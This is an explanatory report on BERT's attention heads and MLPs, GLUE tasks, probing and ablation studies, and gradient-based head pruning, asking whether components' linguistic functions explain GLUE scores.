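# Do the Linguistic Functions of BERT's Components Explain Its GLUE Performance?

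## What are BERT's components, and what would it mean for them to explain a GLUE score?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. It turns English text into a set of vectors. With a small classifier on top, it can label a film review as positive or negative, or decide whether two questions mean the same thing. GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark, is a collection of nine such tasks, also released in 2018. BERT outscored every earlier system on GLUE, and a field nicknamed BERTology developed to study why.

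*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) tried to learn how BERT solves a task by stripping the model down to the parts the task needs and looking up what those parts do. The results were mostly negative. The approach drew on earlier reports that individual parts of BERT do recognisable grammatical work, such as linking a verb to its object, and on other reports that much of the model can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

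### From a sentence to a label

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The pruning study used the smaller one, BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters.

Text enters BERT as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000 ("flightless" becomes "flight" and "less"). Every input begins with a special classification token, and when a task involves two sentences, a separator token marks the boundary between them. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three vectors representing the token itself, its position, and the sentence it belongs to.

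Twelve layers with the same structure then revise these vectors. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), so BERT-base has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Here, "component" means one head or one MLP.

An attention head lets each token draw information from the tokens on both sides of it. For a given token, the head computes a weight for every token in the input, and the weights add up to one. It then transforms the tokens' vectors, averages them using these weights, and maps the result back to 768 numbers. The grid of weights is the head's attention map, which researchers often use to ascribe a function to the head. The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. Only heads move information between tokens, so they are the natural place to look for a relation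 between two words.

Around both blocks runs a residual connection, meaning that the layer adds the block's output to its input instead of replacing the input. The output of the attention block is itself a sum over heads. Prasanna and colleagues put a mask variable in front of each term, which is 1 if the head is on and 0 if it is off:

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}^{(l)}(x)=\sum_{h=1}^{12}\xi^{(h,l)}\,\mathrm{Att}^{(h,l)}(x),\qquad \xi^{(h,l)}\in\{0,1\}$$

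Here $x$ stands for the token vectors that enter layer $l$, and $\mathrm{Att}^{(h,l)}(x)$ for what head $h$ of that layer contributes. The MLP gets a mask variable too:

$$\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}_{\text{out}}(z)=\nu^{(l)}\,\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(z)+z,\qquad \nu^{(l)}\in\{0,1\}$$

Both formulas leave out a normalisation step. In the full model every variable equals 1. If $\nu^{(l)}=0$, the MLP contributes nothing and $z$ passes on to the next layer, so switching a component off does not disconnect the layers around it. A mask sets each of the 156 variables to 1 or 0, and a subnetwork is the set of components the mask leaves on. There are $2^{156}$ possible masks, roughly $10^{47}$.

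Within one layer's attention block, the heads' outputs are summed, so their effects can be tallied separately. But every later layer responds nonlinearly to the total, so a head's effect on the final answer depends on which other components are on. Components also differ greatly in size. A head has about 197,000 weights and an MLP about 4.7 million, as many as 24 heads, so half the heads contain far less than half the weights.

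BERT gets its weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the training procedure picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and BERT has to predict them. Usually a mask token replaces the original, so given "my dog is [MASK]", BERT should predict "hairy". For a fifth of the chosen tokens, the procedure either substitutes a random token or leaves the original in place, because mask tokens never appear in later use. BERT also learns to predict whether one stretch of text followed another in the original. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), and nobody labelled any of it for grammar. BERT picked up whatever it encodes about verbs and objects because that information helped with these predictions.

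Fine-tuning adapts the model to one task. The final vector of the classification token feeds into a new classifier, which has one row of 768 weights per label and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A task with two labels therefore adds 1,536 weights, which start at random values, plus two bias terms in most implementations. Training on the task's labelled examples adjusts the classifier and all the pretrained parameters together. Devlin and colleagues made three passes through the data for each GLUE task. The larger BERT sometimes trained badly on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the best run.

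Prasanna and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds. The seed sets the classifier's starting values, but all five runs start from the same pretrained weights. If a task uses grammatical knowledge located in particular pretrained components, the five runs should therefore depend on mostly the same components.

### The nine tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled the benchmark from existing datasets in *GLUE* (2018). They included tasks with little training data to favour models that carry general linguistic knowledge from one task to another. The table gives the metrics that Prasanna and colleagues report; the official scoring adds a second metric for some tasks. The training set sizes come from Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, which describes a widely used copy of the data. The examples come from that description and from *Exploring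 the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, another Google language model.

| Task | Question | Example and correct answer | Metric | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | "John made Bill master of himself." Acceptable | Matthews correlation | 8,551 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | "hide new secretions from the parental units" Negative | Accuracy | 67,349 |
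| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | Amrozi accuses his brother of distorting evidence; the same, with the clauses reordered. Equivalent | Accuracy | 3,668 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | "A plane is taking off." / "An air plane is taking off." 5.0 | Pearson correlation | 5,749 |
| QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | One asks about life as a maths student, the other about preparing for a language exam. Not duplicates | Accuracy | 363,846 |
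| MNLI | Does sentence 1 entail sentence 2, contradict it, or neither? | Cream skimming has two dimensions, product and geography / "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work." Neither | Accuracy | 392,702 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | "Where did Jebe die?" / "...Jebe died on the road back to Samarkand." Yes | Accuracy | 104,743 |
| RTE | Does sentence 1 entail sentence 2? | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." / "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." No | Accuracy | 2,490 |
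| WNLI | Does sentence 2 resolve the pronoun correctly? | A pin goes through a carrot; "it had a hole" / "The carrot had a hole." Yes | Accuracy | 635 |

CoLA is the only GLUE task that tests grammar directly. Its sentences come from books and articles on linguistic theory, and each is labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. In the other tasks, grammar at most helps a model find the answer. If the linguistic functions of BERT's components matter anywhere on GLUE, they ought to matter on CoLA.

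Some evidence suggests that pretraining also matters most for CoLA. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reports that T5 averaged 83.3 on GLUE with pretraining and 66.2 without it. The CoLA score fell from 53.8 to 12.3, while SST-2 fell only from 92.7 to 80.6. The two tasks use different metrics, so one can't compare the drops point for point, and neither drop shows what the pretrained weights contributed.

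The metrics need some care in any case. Matthews correlation runs from -1 to 1 and gives 0 for uninformed guessing. Accuracy has no such fixed floor: on MRPC's development set, always answering "equivalent" scores 68%. (Development sets are the held-out examples with public labels. Prasanna and colleagues used them throughout, since GLUE's test labels are not publicly distributed.)

WNLI results are unreliable and best ignored. Some of its development sentences also occur in the training data with the opposite label, so a model that memorises its training examples gets them wrong. One of Wang and colleagues' baselines scored 9.9% on WNLI, a task with only two possible answers. Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their average, and when Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT's components for it, the pruning removed the whole model.

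On the other eight tasks, BERT-base averaged 79.6, against 75.1 for OpenAI's GPT, a model of nearly the same design that represents each token using only the context to its left. These scores are now of historical interest because systems passed GLUE's estimate of human performance in 2019, the same year a harder successor, SuperGLUE, appeared. But in 2026 people still use BERT-type encoders to classify, tag and retrieve text with little compute, developers still release new ones, and BERT remains a standard tool in language research.

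### The hypothesis as a chain

In *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, a plainer account of the same study in The Gradient, Anna Rogers proposed using pruning to analyse a model rather than to shrink it. Much of the earlier work had used probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal states to test whether those states can be used to predict some property. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the fine-tuned model uses it. Pruning seemed to avoid this problem because researchers choose which components to keep based on the model's performance on the task itself.

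Spelled out, the hypothesis has four links:

1. Individual components have linguistic functions.
2. Pruning keeps the components that a task needs.
3. The components that pruning keeps are the ones with linguistic functions.
4. Their functions therefore explain the score and reveal how BERT reasons on the task.

A linguistic function has to be a consistent role. A head whose attention map connects verbs to their objects may not have one, because the object often comes right after the verb in English, and a head that always attends a word or two to the right would produce much the same map. If most of the heads with supposed functions did no better than such a fixed rule, the hypothesis would fail at the start. It would also be weakened if a function visible in the pretrained model disappeared during fine-tuning.

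It is easier to test whether pruning finds what a task needs. One can check whether the same number of randomly chosen components does as well, or whether pruning with another seed keeps the same components. If random choices score well, or each seed keeps different components, that is evidence against the task needing those particular components, but weaker evidence against it needing their function. For example, if two heads both link verbs to objects, either can be removed without harm while the other stays. Pruning then removes one more or less by chance, so the head that remains can differ between runs even though the task always depends on verb-object links. Rogers's article in The Gradient allows for this kind of redundancy, and also for the possibility that the importance scores that guide pruning are too crude to identify the components that matter.

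We can only tell whether pruning favours linguistic components by comparing the components it keeps with the whole model. If 40% of the remaining heads have some linguistic function, but so do 40% of all 144 heads, then pruning has not favoured linguistic heads. That would be evidence against the hypothesis, but the less selective the pruning, the weaker the evidence. Heads kept almost at random will resemble the rest of the model however BERT solves the task.

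The claim that these functions explain the score is the most ambitious step, and it could be false even if every earlier step held. A head that links verbs to objects might also carry other information, such as which words two sentences share, and BERT might use only that information in a paraphrase task. The hypothesis would fail if researchers could remove the grammatical information without changing the score, or if shortcuts in the data were enough to reach the same score. It would be better supported if removing the verb-object head made BERT fail mostly on examples where the answer depends on who did what to whom.

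The components that survive pruning may also account for only part of BERT's score. Prasanna and colleagues pruned for as long as the model kept 90% of its full performance. BERT-base gets about 87% on MRPC, so a subnetwork could meet this threshold with 78%. Always giving the same answer scores 68%, so such a subnetwork keeps only about half of BERT's advantage over a constant guess. The examples it loses may be the ones that require grammar.

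### Encoding, use and location

People discussing this hypothesis tend to conflate three claims: that BERT encodes linguistic information, that it uses this information on GLUE, and that single components hold it. For example, BERT encodes the number of a verb's subject if one can recover "singular" or "plural" from its internal vectors. It uses that information on a task if removing or changing the information would change its answers. A single component holds the information if it is stored or computed in one head or MLP rather than across many.

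BERT could encode the full structure of "a dull film with a brilliant cast" and still classify the review by adding up the sentiment of its adjectives. Or it could rely heavily on grammar but spread the processing over a dozen heads, none of which appears to encode grammar by itself. The pruning test would then be negative even though BERT does use grammar. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out linguistic information in combinations of components.

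Probes test what a component encodes. Evidence that the model uses that information has to come from interventions such as ablation, where one switches a component off or replaces its output with an average and checks how the answers change. Comparing the surviving heads with the rest tests the claims about use and location together, so a negative result doesn't by itself show which claim failed. The comparison also leaves out the MLPs, which have no attention maps to inspect and hold two thirds of the weights in BERT's layers.

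## What have studies found that BERT's components do?

*A Primer in BERTology*, by Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), surveys more than 150 studies of BERT. Two of these researchers also co-wrote the pruning paper. The surveyed findings made it seem plausible that BERT's components perform grammatical functions.

When a sentence has a blank in place of its verb, BERT gives a higher score to the verb form that agrees with the subject, even if the sentence is meaningless or a clause with other nouns separates the subject from the blank. Classifiers can identify parts of speech, phrases and grammatical roles from BERT's vectors. BERT also encodes information about meaning, scoring "to tip a chef" above "to tip a robin" but below "to tip a waiter". For some kinds of fact, having BERT fill in blanks like "Cats like to chase ___" works about as well as methods that rely on a knowledge base.

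Rogers and colleagues also list many failures. Replacing the names in a text changes 85% of BERT's decisions about which expressions refer to the same person or thing. BERT can produce the facts that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but it can't infer that houses are bigger than people. Allyson Ettinger found that its predictions stayed the same when she shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects, which counts most against the idea that it relies on grammar.

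Either BERT's grammatical knowledge is incomplete, or its tasks don't require it. Rogers and colleagues think the second is more likely, because extra training on parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) hardly improves results on other tasks. That evidence seems weak, because the extra training would also make little difference if pretraining had already supplied all the grammar the tasks require.

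The survey also describes roughly how the layers differ. Information about word order is strongest in the lowest layers and fades around layer 4 of BERT-base, while information about sentence structure grows. Studies using quite different methods agree that syntax is easiest to detect in the middle layers, at about layers 6 to 9. The last layers adapt most to the task. But the pruning hypothesis depends on individual components having their own functions, and the main evidence for such functions comes from attention maps.

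### Heads that follow one grammatical relation

In a dependency tree, every word except one depends on another word, which this report calls its parent. (Linguists call it the "head", but BERT also has attention heads.) In "the dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased" as its subject and object, and "the" depends on "dog".

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a ready-made rule for finding parents. They ran the pretrained model, with no fine-tuning, on Wall Street Journal sentences that came with dependency trees. BERT splits about 8% of the words into several tokens, so they first merged the attention maps into word-to-word maps. If $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to word $j$ while updating word $i$, the head's guess for the parent of word $i$ is the other word with the most weight:

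$$\hat{p}_h(i)=\arg\max_{j\neq i}\ \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$$

The guess ignores the separator and classification tokens. A head's accuracy on a relation is the share of words in that relation for which the guess is right. Clark and colleagues also scored the opposite direction, from parent to dependent, but this worked better only for objects of prepositions. Choosing the best head is the only step that learns from the annotated trees.

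For comparison, they used a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that works best for each relation. For direct objects, the rule picks the word two places to the left, such as "ate" for "apple" in "ate an apple", and is right 40% of the time. The table lists the relations they report, ordered by how much more accurate the best head is than the rule. "8-10" means head 10 in layer 8.

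| Relation | Example (dependent in italics) | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | ate an *apple* | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner | *the* old dog | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* eaten | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | in the *garden* | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Clausal complement | said she *left* | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 |
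| Clause marker | *because* she left | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 |
| Possessive | *her* apple | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Subject | *she* left | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Auxiliary | *has* left | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 |
| Adverb | *quickly* left | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 |
| Particle | gave *up* | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Adjective | *red* apple | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Preposition | sat *in* the garden | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
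| Noun modifier | *apple* tree | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |

For the top seven relations, the best head beats a rule based only on word position by more than 30 points, so position alone can't explain its accuracy. For the bottom six, the margin is less than 10 points. The particle head has the highest accuracy in the table, but it is among the weakest evidence of a linguistic function because a rule that always picks the previous word does nearly as well. Only nine heads fill the table's fourteen rows, all of them in layer 4 or layers 6 to 9. Other heads may be nearly as accurate, but the table identifies functions for only 6% of BERT's heads.

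*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) provides a control for the possibility that a search through 144 heads finds a good one by luck. The researchers ran a similar search, with different sentences, on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on a copy with random weights. The best head for direct objects scored 86.4% in the trained model and 12.9% in the random one, while the fixed-distance rule scored 40.5%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. The pattern across relations was also similar, with the best head beating the rule clearly for subjects (60.7% against 40.4%) and slightly for adjectives (84.0% against 78.7%).

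One head does something closer to semantics by finding coreference links, which connect expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the president" and a later "she". Clark and colleagues found that this head, 5-4, picks out a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple system of hand-written rules.

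### No head tracks the whole tree

The best single head for all relations together finds 34.5% of parents, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Htut and colleagues used a method better suited to recovering complete trees. They treated each attention map as a network of weighted links and computed its maximum spanning tree, which is the tree that connects all the words with the greatest total weight. They also gave the algorithm the correct root word. The resulting trees were much better than those from random weights, but only slightly better than a chain in which each word attaches to its neighbour.

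The poor spanning trees don't show that the attention maps lack syntax, because the method used to build them may be unsuitable. As *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) points out, the method assumes that words in a grammatical relation attend to each other more than other words do. But a head may also give two words a high weight because they corefer or have similar meanings.

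Clark and colleagues got much further by combining heads. They trained a small parser whose only input was the attention maps, with two learned weights per head, one for each direction:

$$p(i\mid j)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^{(k)}_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^{(k)}_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $p(i\mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$. This parser found 61% of parents. It found 77% when the weights could also depend on the two words, so that the determiner head counts for more with "the" and "cat". A parser that used the words and their distance but no attention found 58%, and one that used attention from a mostly random BERT found 30%.

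Together, BERT's attention maps contain a good deal of syntax that no single head contains. If a task needs whole sentence structures, a list of what each head does would poorly describe how BERT performs it.

### What most attention goes to

Grammatical relations account for a small part of BERT's attention. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention goes to the separator token. Their inputs had up to 128 tokens, including two separators, so attention spread evenly across a full-length input would give each separator less than 1%. Nine heads put over half their attention on the previous or the next token.

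Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to a word. In head 8-10, for example, objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also measured how much small changes in each attention weight affect BERT's pretraining loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on the loss. If they are right, a head can have a real grammatical function and still direct most of its attention to the separator.

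Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, classified the maps by their overall shape. In a picture of a map, each row is a token that attends and each column a token that receives attention. They found five recurring patterns:

- Vertical: all tokens attend to the same one or two, usually the classification or separator token, which makes a stripe.
- Diagonal: each token attends to the one before or after it.
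- Vertical plus diagonal: a mix of both.
- Block: in a task with two sentences, tokens attend within their own sentence.
- Heterogeneous: the map varies with the input and has no fixed shape.

Kovaleva and colleagues expected to find linguistic functions mainly in heterogeneous maps. To count these, they labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier on the labels. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1, and they ran it on the maps of BERT models fine-tuned for seven GLUE tasks. The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP. They call this an upper bound on the share of maps with linguistic functions, since a map without a fixed shape need not reflect anything linguistic. They left out CoLA, the one GLUE task that tests grammar directly, citing problems with how its judgements came about.

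The bound can also miss heads that have linguistic functions. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, the candidates had diagonal maps, because English puts related words close together. The particle head 6-7 would presumably look diagonal as well, and a head like 8-10, which attends to the separator whenever it has no object to handle, could easily look vertical. The shape of a map is thus a rough guide to a head's function, which is a problem for any study that counts heterogeneous heads.

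Fine-tuning changes the attention maps surprisingly little. Kovaleva and colleagues compared each head's maps before and after fine-tuning, and on every task except QQP the largest changes were in the last two layers. Yet fine-tuning raised the pretrained model's scores by 35.9 points on average. Some heads started to attend more to nouns, direct objects or negation words, but these weights remained negligible compared with those for the special tokens.

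Htut and colleagues tested the grammatical heads in BERT-large before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on CoLA lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 84.2% for direct objects and from 60.7% to 59.7% for subjects. Fine-tuning on MNLI had a larger effect on links between clauses, raising accuracy on clauses that serve as subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%, though these are rare. The functions found in pretrained BERT therefore mostly survive fine-tuning, which removes one way the hypothesis could have failed. But if training on grammatical judgements leaves the grammatical heads almost unchanged, BERT's gains on CoLA must come largely from elsewhere, such as the classifier, the MLPs, or how later layers use these heads' output.

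### One head, several roles

By 2021 studies had called heads "syntactic", "local" or "positional" using different scores and different cut-offs, mostly with one role per head and with averages that a few unusual sentences could inflate. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, proposed one test for all roles. For each role and token they define a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with this role ought to attend to. For a local head the sieve contains the tokens up to about two places away, for a syntactic head the tokens in a grammatical relation with the current one, for a block head those in the same sentence, and for a delimiter head the classification and separator tokens. The sieve bias score compares average attention inside the sieve $S$ with average attention over the whole input $I$:

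$$\beta_h(t,I)=\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\alpha_h(t,s)}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t'\in I}\alpha_h(t,t')}$$

Pande and colleagues assign a role to an attention head if its mean score over 1,000 inputs is significantly greater than 3. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. They test each role separately, so one head can have several. They studied BERT-base models fine-tuned for QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2. Fewer than 2% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, so the outcomes were clear-cut.

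Heads with several roles were common, especially in the middle layers, though on QQP they were concentrated in lower layers. One head in the QNLI model met the criteria for eight of the nine detailed roles. On average, 73% of heads were delimiter heads and only 9% had no role. About 71% of syntactic heads were also local (42% to 89% across tasks), and the syntactic and local scores were strongly correlated (0.73 to 0.85).

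These numbers depend heavily on the threshold score of 3. In an input of 40 tokens, an even share of attention is 2.5%, so a head needs to put only 7.5% of its attention on a related word to reach 3. Clark and colleagues required the related word to receive more attention than any other word. Pande and colleagues also didn't compare syntactic heads with a fixed-distance rule. Because related words are often adjacent, the same attention can count towards both the local and the syntactic role. Their figures are best read as evidence that many heads tend to favour grammatically related words. The stricter test in the table above supports specialised functions for far fewer heads.

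Even so, the overlap means that a head with a grammatical function may survive pruning because of another of its roles.

### Reading the vectors with probes

Attention maps show where a head takes information from but not what it passes on, and MLPs have no attention maps. Probes avoid both limitations by using the token vectors instead. *A Primer in BERTology* reports that syntax is hard to find directly in the attention weights and much easier to recover from token vectors.

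In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used classifiers called probes to find where in BERT different kinds of information appear. They froze the pretrained weights so that BERT couldn't adapt to the probe, and gave the probe only the vectors of one or two stretches of text. The probe had to predict a label from these vectors, such as "organisation" for "Toronto". The eight labelling tasks ranged from parts of speech to coreference.

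They located the information in two ways. In the first, the probe receives a weighted average of all layers and learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which add up to one. The average layer under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, indicates where the probe finds the most useful information. In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$, then

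$$\bar{E}_\Delta=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, leaving aside examples that need no context.

Both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The paper's title refers to older language software, which ran these steps in much the same sequence. The order held on average in both BERT-base and BERT-large, but individual sentences can depart from it. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label "toronto" as a place, then change the label to an organisation (the sports team) after identifying it as the thing that was "smoked".

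Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network. If a task depends mainly on semantics, there may therefore be no small set of components for pruning to find. Tenney and colleagues also found that the probes got most examples right in very early layers. They attributed this to the fact that many labels can be guessed from shallow statistics, without the structure the task is supposed to test.

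Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors encode complete trees. The number of links between two words in a tree gives a distance. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four, though "store" stands right next to it. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) includes a proof that these distances determine the tree, without the directions of the links. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a matrix $B$ that makes distances between vectors match distances in the tree:

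$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

They trained a single $B$ on all the parsed sentences to minimise the difference between this squared distance and the number of links. On new sentences, they rebuilt each tree by choosing the links that connected all the words with the smallest total distance. With vectors from layer 7 of BERT-base, this recovered 79.8% of the links. Joining each word to the next recovered 48.9%, and the strongest baseline, which passes context-free word vectors through an untrained network, recovered 59.8%. A matrix with 64 or 128 dimensions did as well as a larger one, so the information about the tree takes up a small part of the 768-dimensional space.

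Researchers still use the method on much larger language models, for example in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026).

A probe's accuracy partly reflects the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random labels, so its success on real labels is better evidence about the model. The structural probe is also linear, and the weak results of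 its baselines suggest that it doesn't simply learn to parse. Its exact scores still depend on its design. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* reports that an equally small parser recovered more links than the probe did in seven of nine languages.

The bigger limitation for the pruning hypothesis is that these probes can locate information in a layer but can't show which component put it there. A probe of layer 7 examines the vectors that leave that layer, which contain the summed contributions of every head and MLP up to that point.

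### From presence to use

These studies provide strong evidence that pretrained BERT contains grammatical information and that a modest number of heads track particular relations. They provide much less evidence about GLUE, because Clark, Tenney, and Hewitt and Manning all studied pretrained models that hadn't been fine-tuned for a task. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the model uses the information they find, and that the model may contain patterns the probes miss. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article to the structural probe paper, notes that a probe can only show that a model encodes something in a form that probe can extract. Clark and colleagues state that they wanted to know what heads learn, even if a later task doesn't always use it.

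*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformer models such as BERT. BERT accounts for 30% of the results. Only 19% of the studies intervene on a model to see what its behaviour depends on.

Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". In 473 annotated sentences, two of BERT's 144 heads stood out for making these links. Disabling either head by making its attention uniform didn't reduce accuracy on any of their GLUE tasks. They concluded that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this information, but they disabled the heads one at a time, so each might have compensated for the loss of the other. On STS-B and RTE, however, the models did rely on a particular pair of heads, whose attention maps showed high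 weights on words that occurred in both sentences.

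## How are the subnetworks that perform well found?

Pruning can only isolate the parts of BERT that a task needs if the task doesn't need every part. Two papers from 2019 showed that tasks can do without many parts.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and then replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. For most heads, accuracy barely changed. They also removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In the worst case accuracy fell by just under 1%, and the change was not statistically significant for any layer. Choosing the best head on the test data could make the losses look smaller than they are, so they repeated the experiment with heads chosen on 5,000 training examples and found almost the same losses.

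Both experiments leave the other eleven layers intact. When Michel and colleagues removed heads across the whole model, 10% at a time, they could remove about 40% on MNLI, up to 50% on CoLA and MRPC, and 60% on SST-2 before accuracy noticeably dropped. Removing more made scores fall sharply. BERT can therefore lose almost any single head without much harm, but not most of them at once, as one would expect if heads duplicate each other's work.

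Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by making their attention uniform, and on every task, disabling at least one of the heads raised the score. The largest gain from disabling a single head was 0.1 points on STS-B and 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling all 12 heads of the first layer raised RTE by 3.2 points. That is only about nine of RTE's 277 development examples, and testing 144 heads will find a few that help by luck. But on MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head also helped on average, which lucky selection can't explain.

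Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, avoided the selection problem by choosing heads on one set of questions and testing on another. They used three newer language models of about 3 billion parameters. For each model and task, they removed each head on its own, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tested removing every combination of up to three of those. Removing the chosen heads raised accuracy on the unseen questions in all 12 pairings of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. They also proved, for a very simplified attention model, that training on two conflicting tasks can concentrate the conflict in one head, whose removal then helps one task and harms the other. It is not known whether this happens in real models. Either way, some heads lower accuracy on a task, and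 a method for ranking heads has to account for them.

### Scoring a component by its gradient

Testing every mask is impossible, so Michel and colleagues ranked heads by a cheap estimate of what removing each would do. If one treats the mask variable $\xi_h$ of head $h$ as a continuous quantity instead of an on-off switch, the loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ on an example $x$ has a derivative with respect to it, and a straight-line approximation gives

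$$\mathcal{L}(x)\big|_{\xi_h=0}\;\approx\;\mathcal{L}(x)\big|_{\xi_h=1}-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

A negative derivative means that removing the head would raise the loss, so the head helps on this example. A positive one means that it hurts. The importance score is the average size of the derivative over $N$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

$$I_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_n)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

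The attention block's output is the sum of $\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ over heads, so with all heads on, the chain rule turns this into

$$I_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x_n)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_n)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x_n)}\right|$$

A head therefore scores high when its output is large and points in a direction that affects the loss. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the derivatives for all heads, so scoring takes no more computation than training on the same examples. Michel and colleagues also tried ranking heads by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone. That was slower and gave worse results, perhaps because most of the drops are too small to distinguish from noise.

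Here is an invented example with two layers, A and B, of two heads each, and a dataset of two sentences.

| Head | Derivative, sentence 1 | Derivative, sentence 2 | Plain average | Importance score | Score after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | -0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A2 | -0.90 | -0.70 | -0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B1 | 0.04 | -0.06 | -0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| B2 | -0.10 | -0.14 | -0.12 | 0.12 | 0.92 |

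Head A1 shows why the score uses absolute values. Its effect is large on both sentences but in opposite directions, so a plain average would make it look useless.

The last column shows each score divided by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, which is 1.00 for A and 0.13 for B. Michel and colleagues took this step from earlier work on pruning image networks. Derivatives can differ in scale from layer to layer, and without the division, pruning two heads here would remove both heads of layer B. With it, pruning removes B1 and A1, and each layer keeps its higher-scoring head. But the division also removes real differences between layers. A1 is pruned before B2, although A1's raw score is five times as high.

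The score uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish heads that help from heads that hurt. A head that consistently hurts performance on the task therefore counts as important, and pruning tends to keep it.

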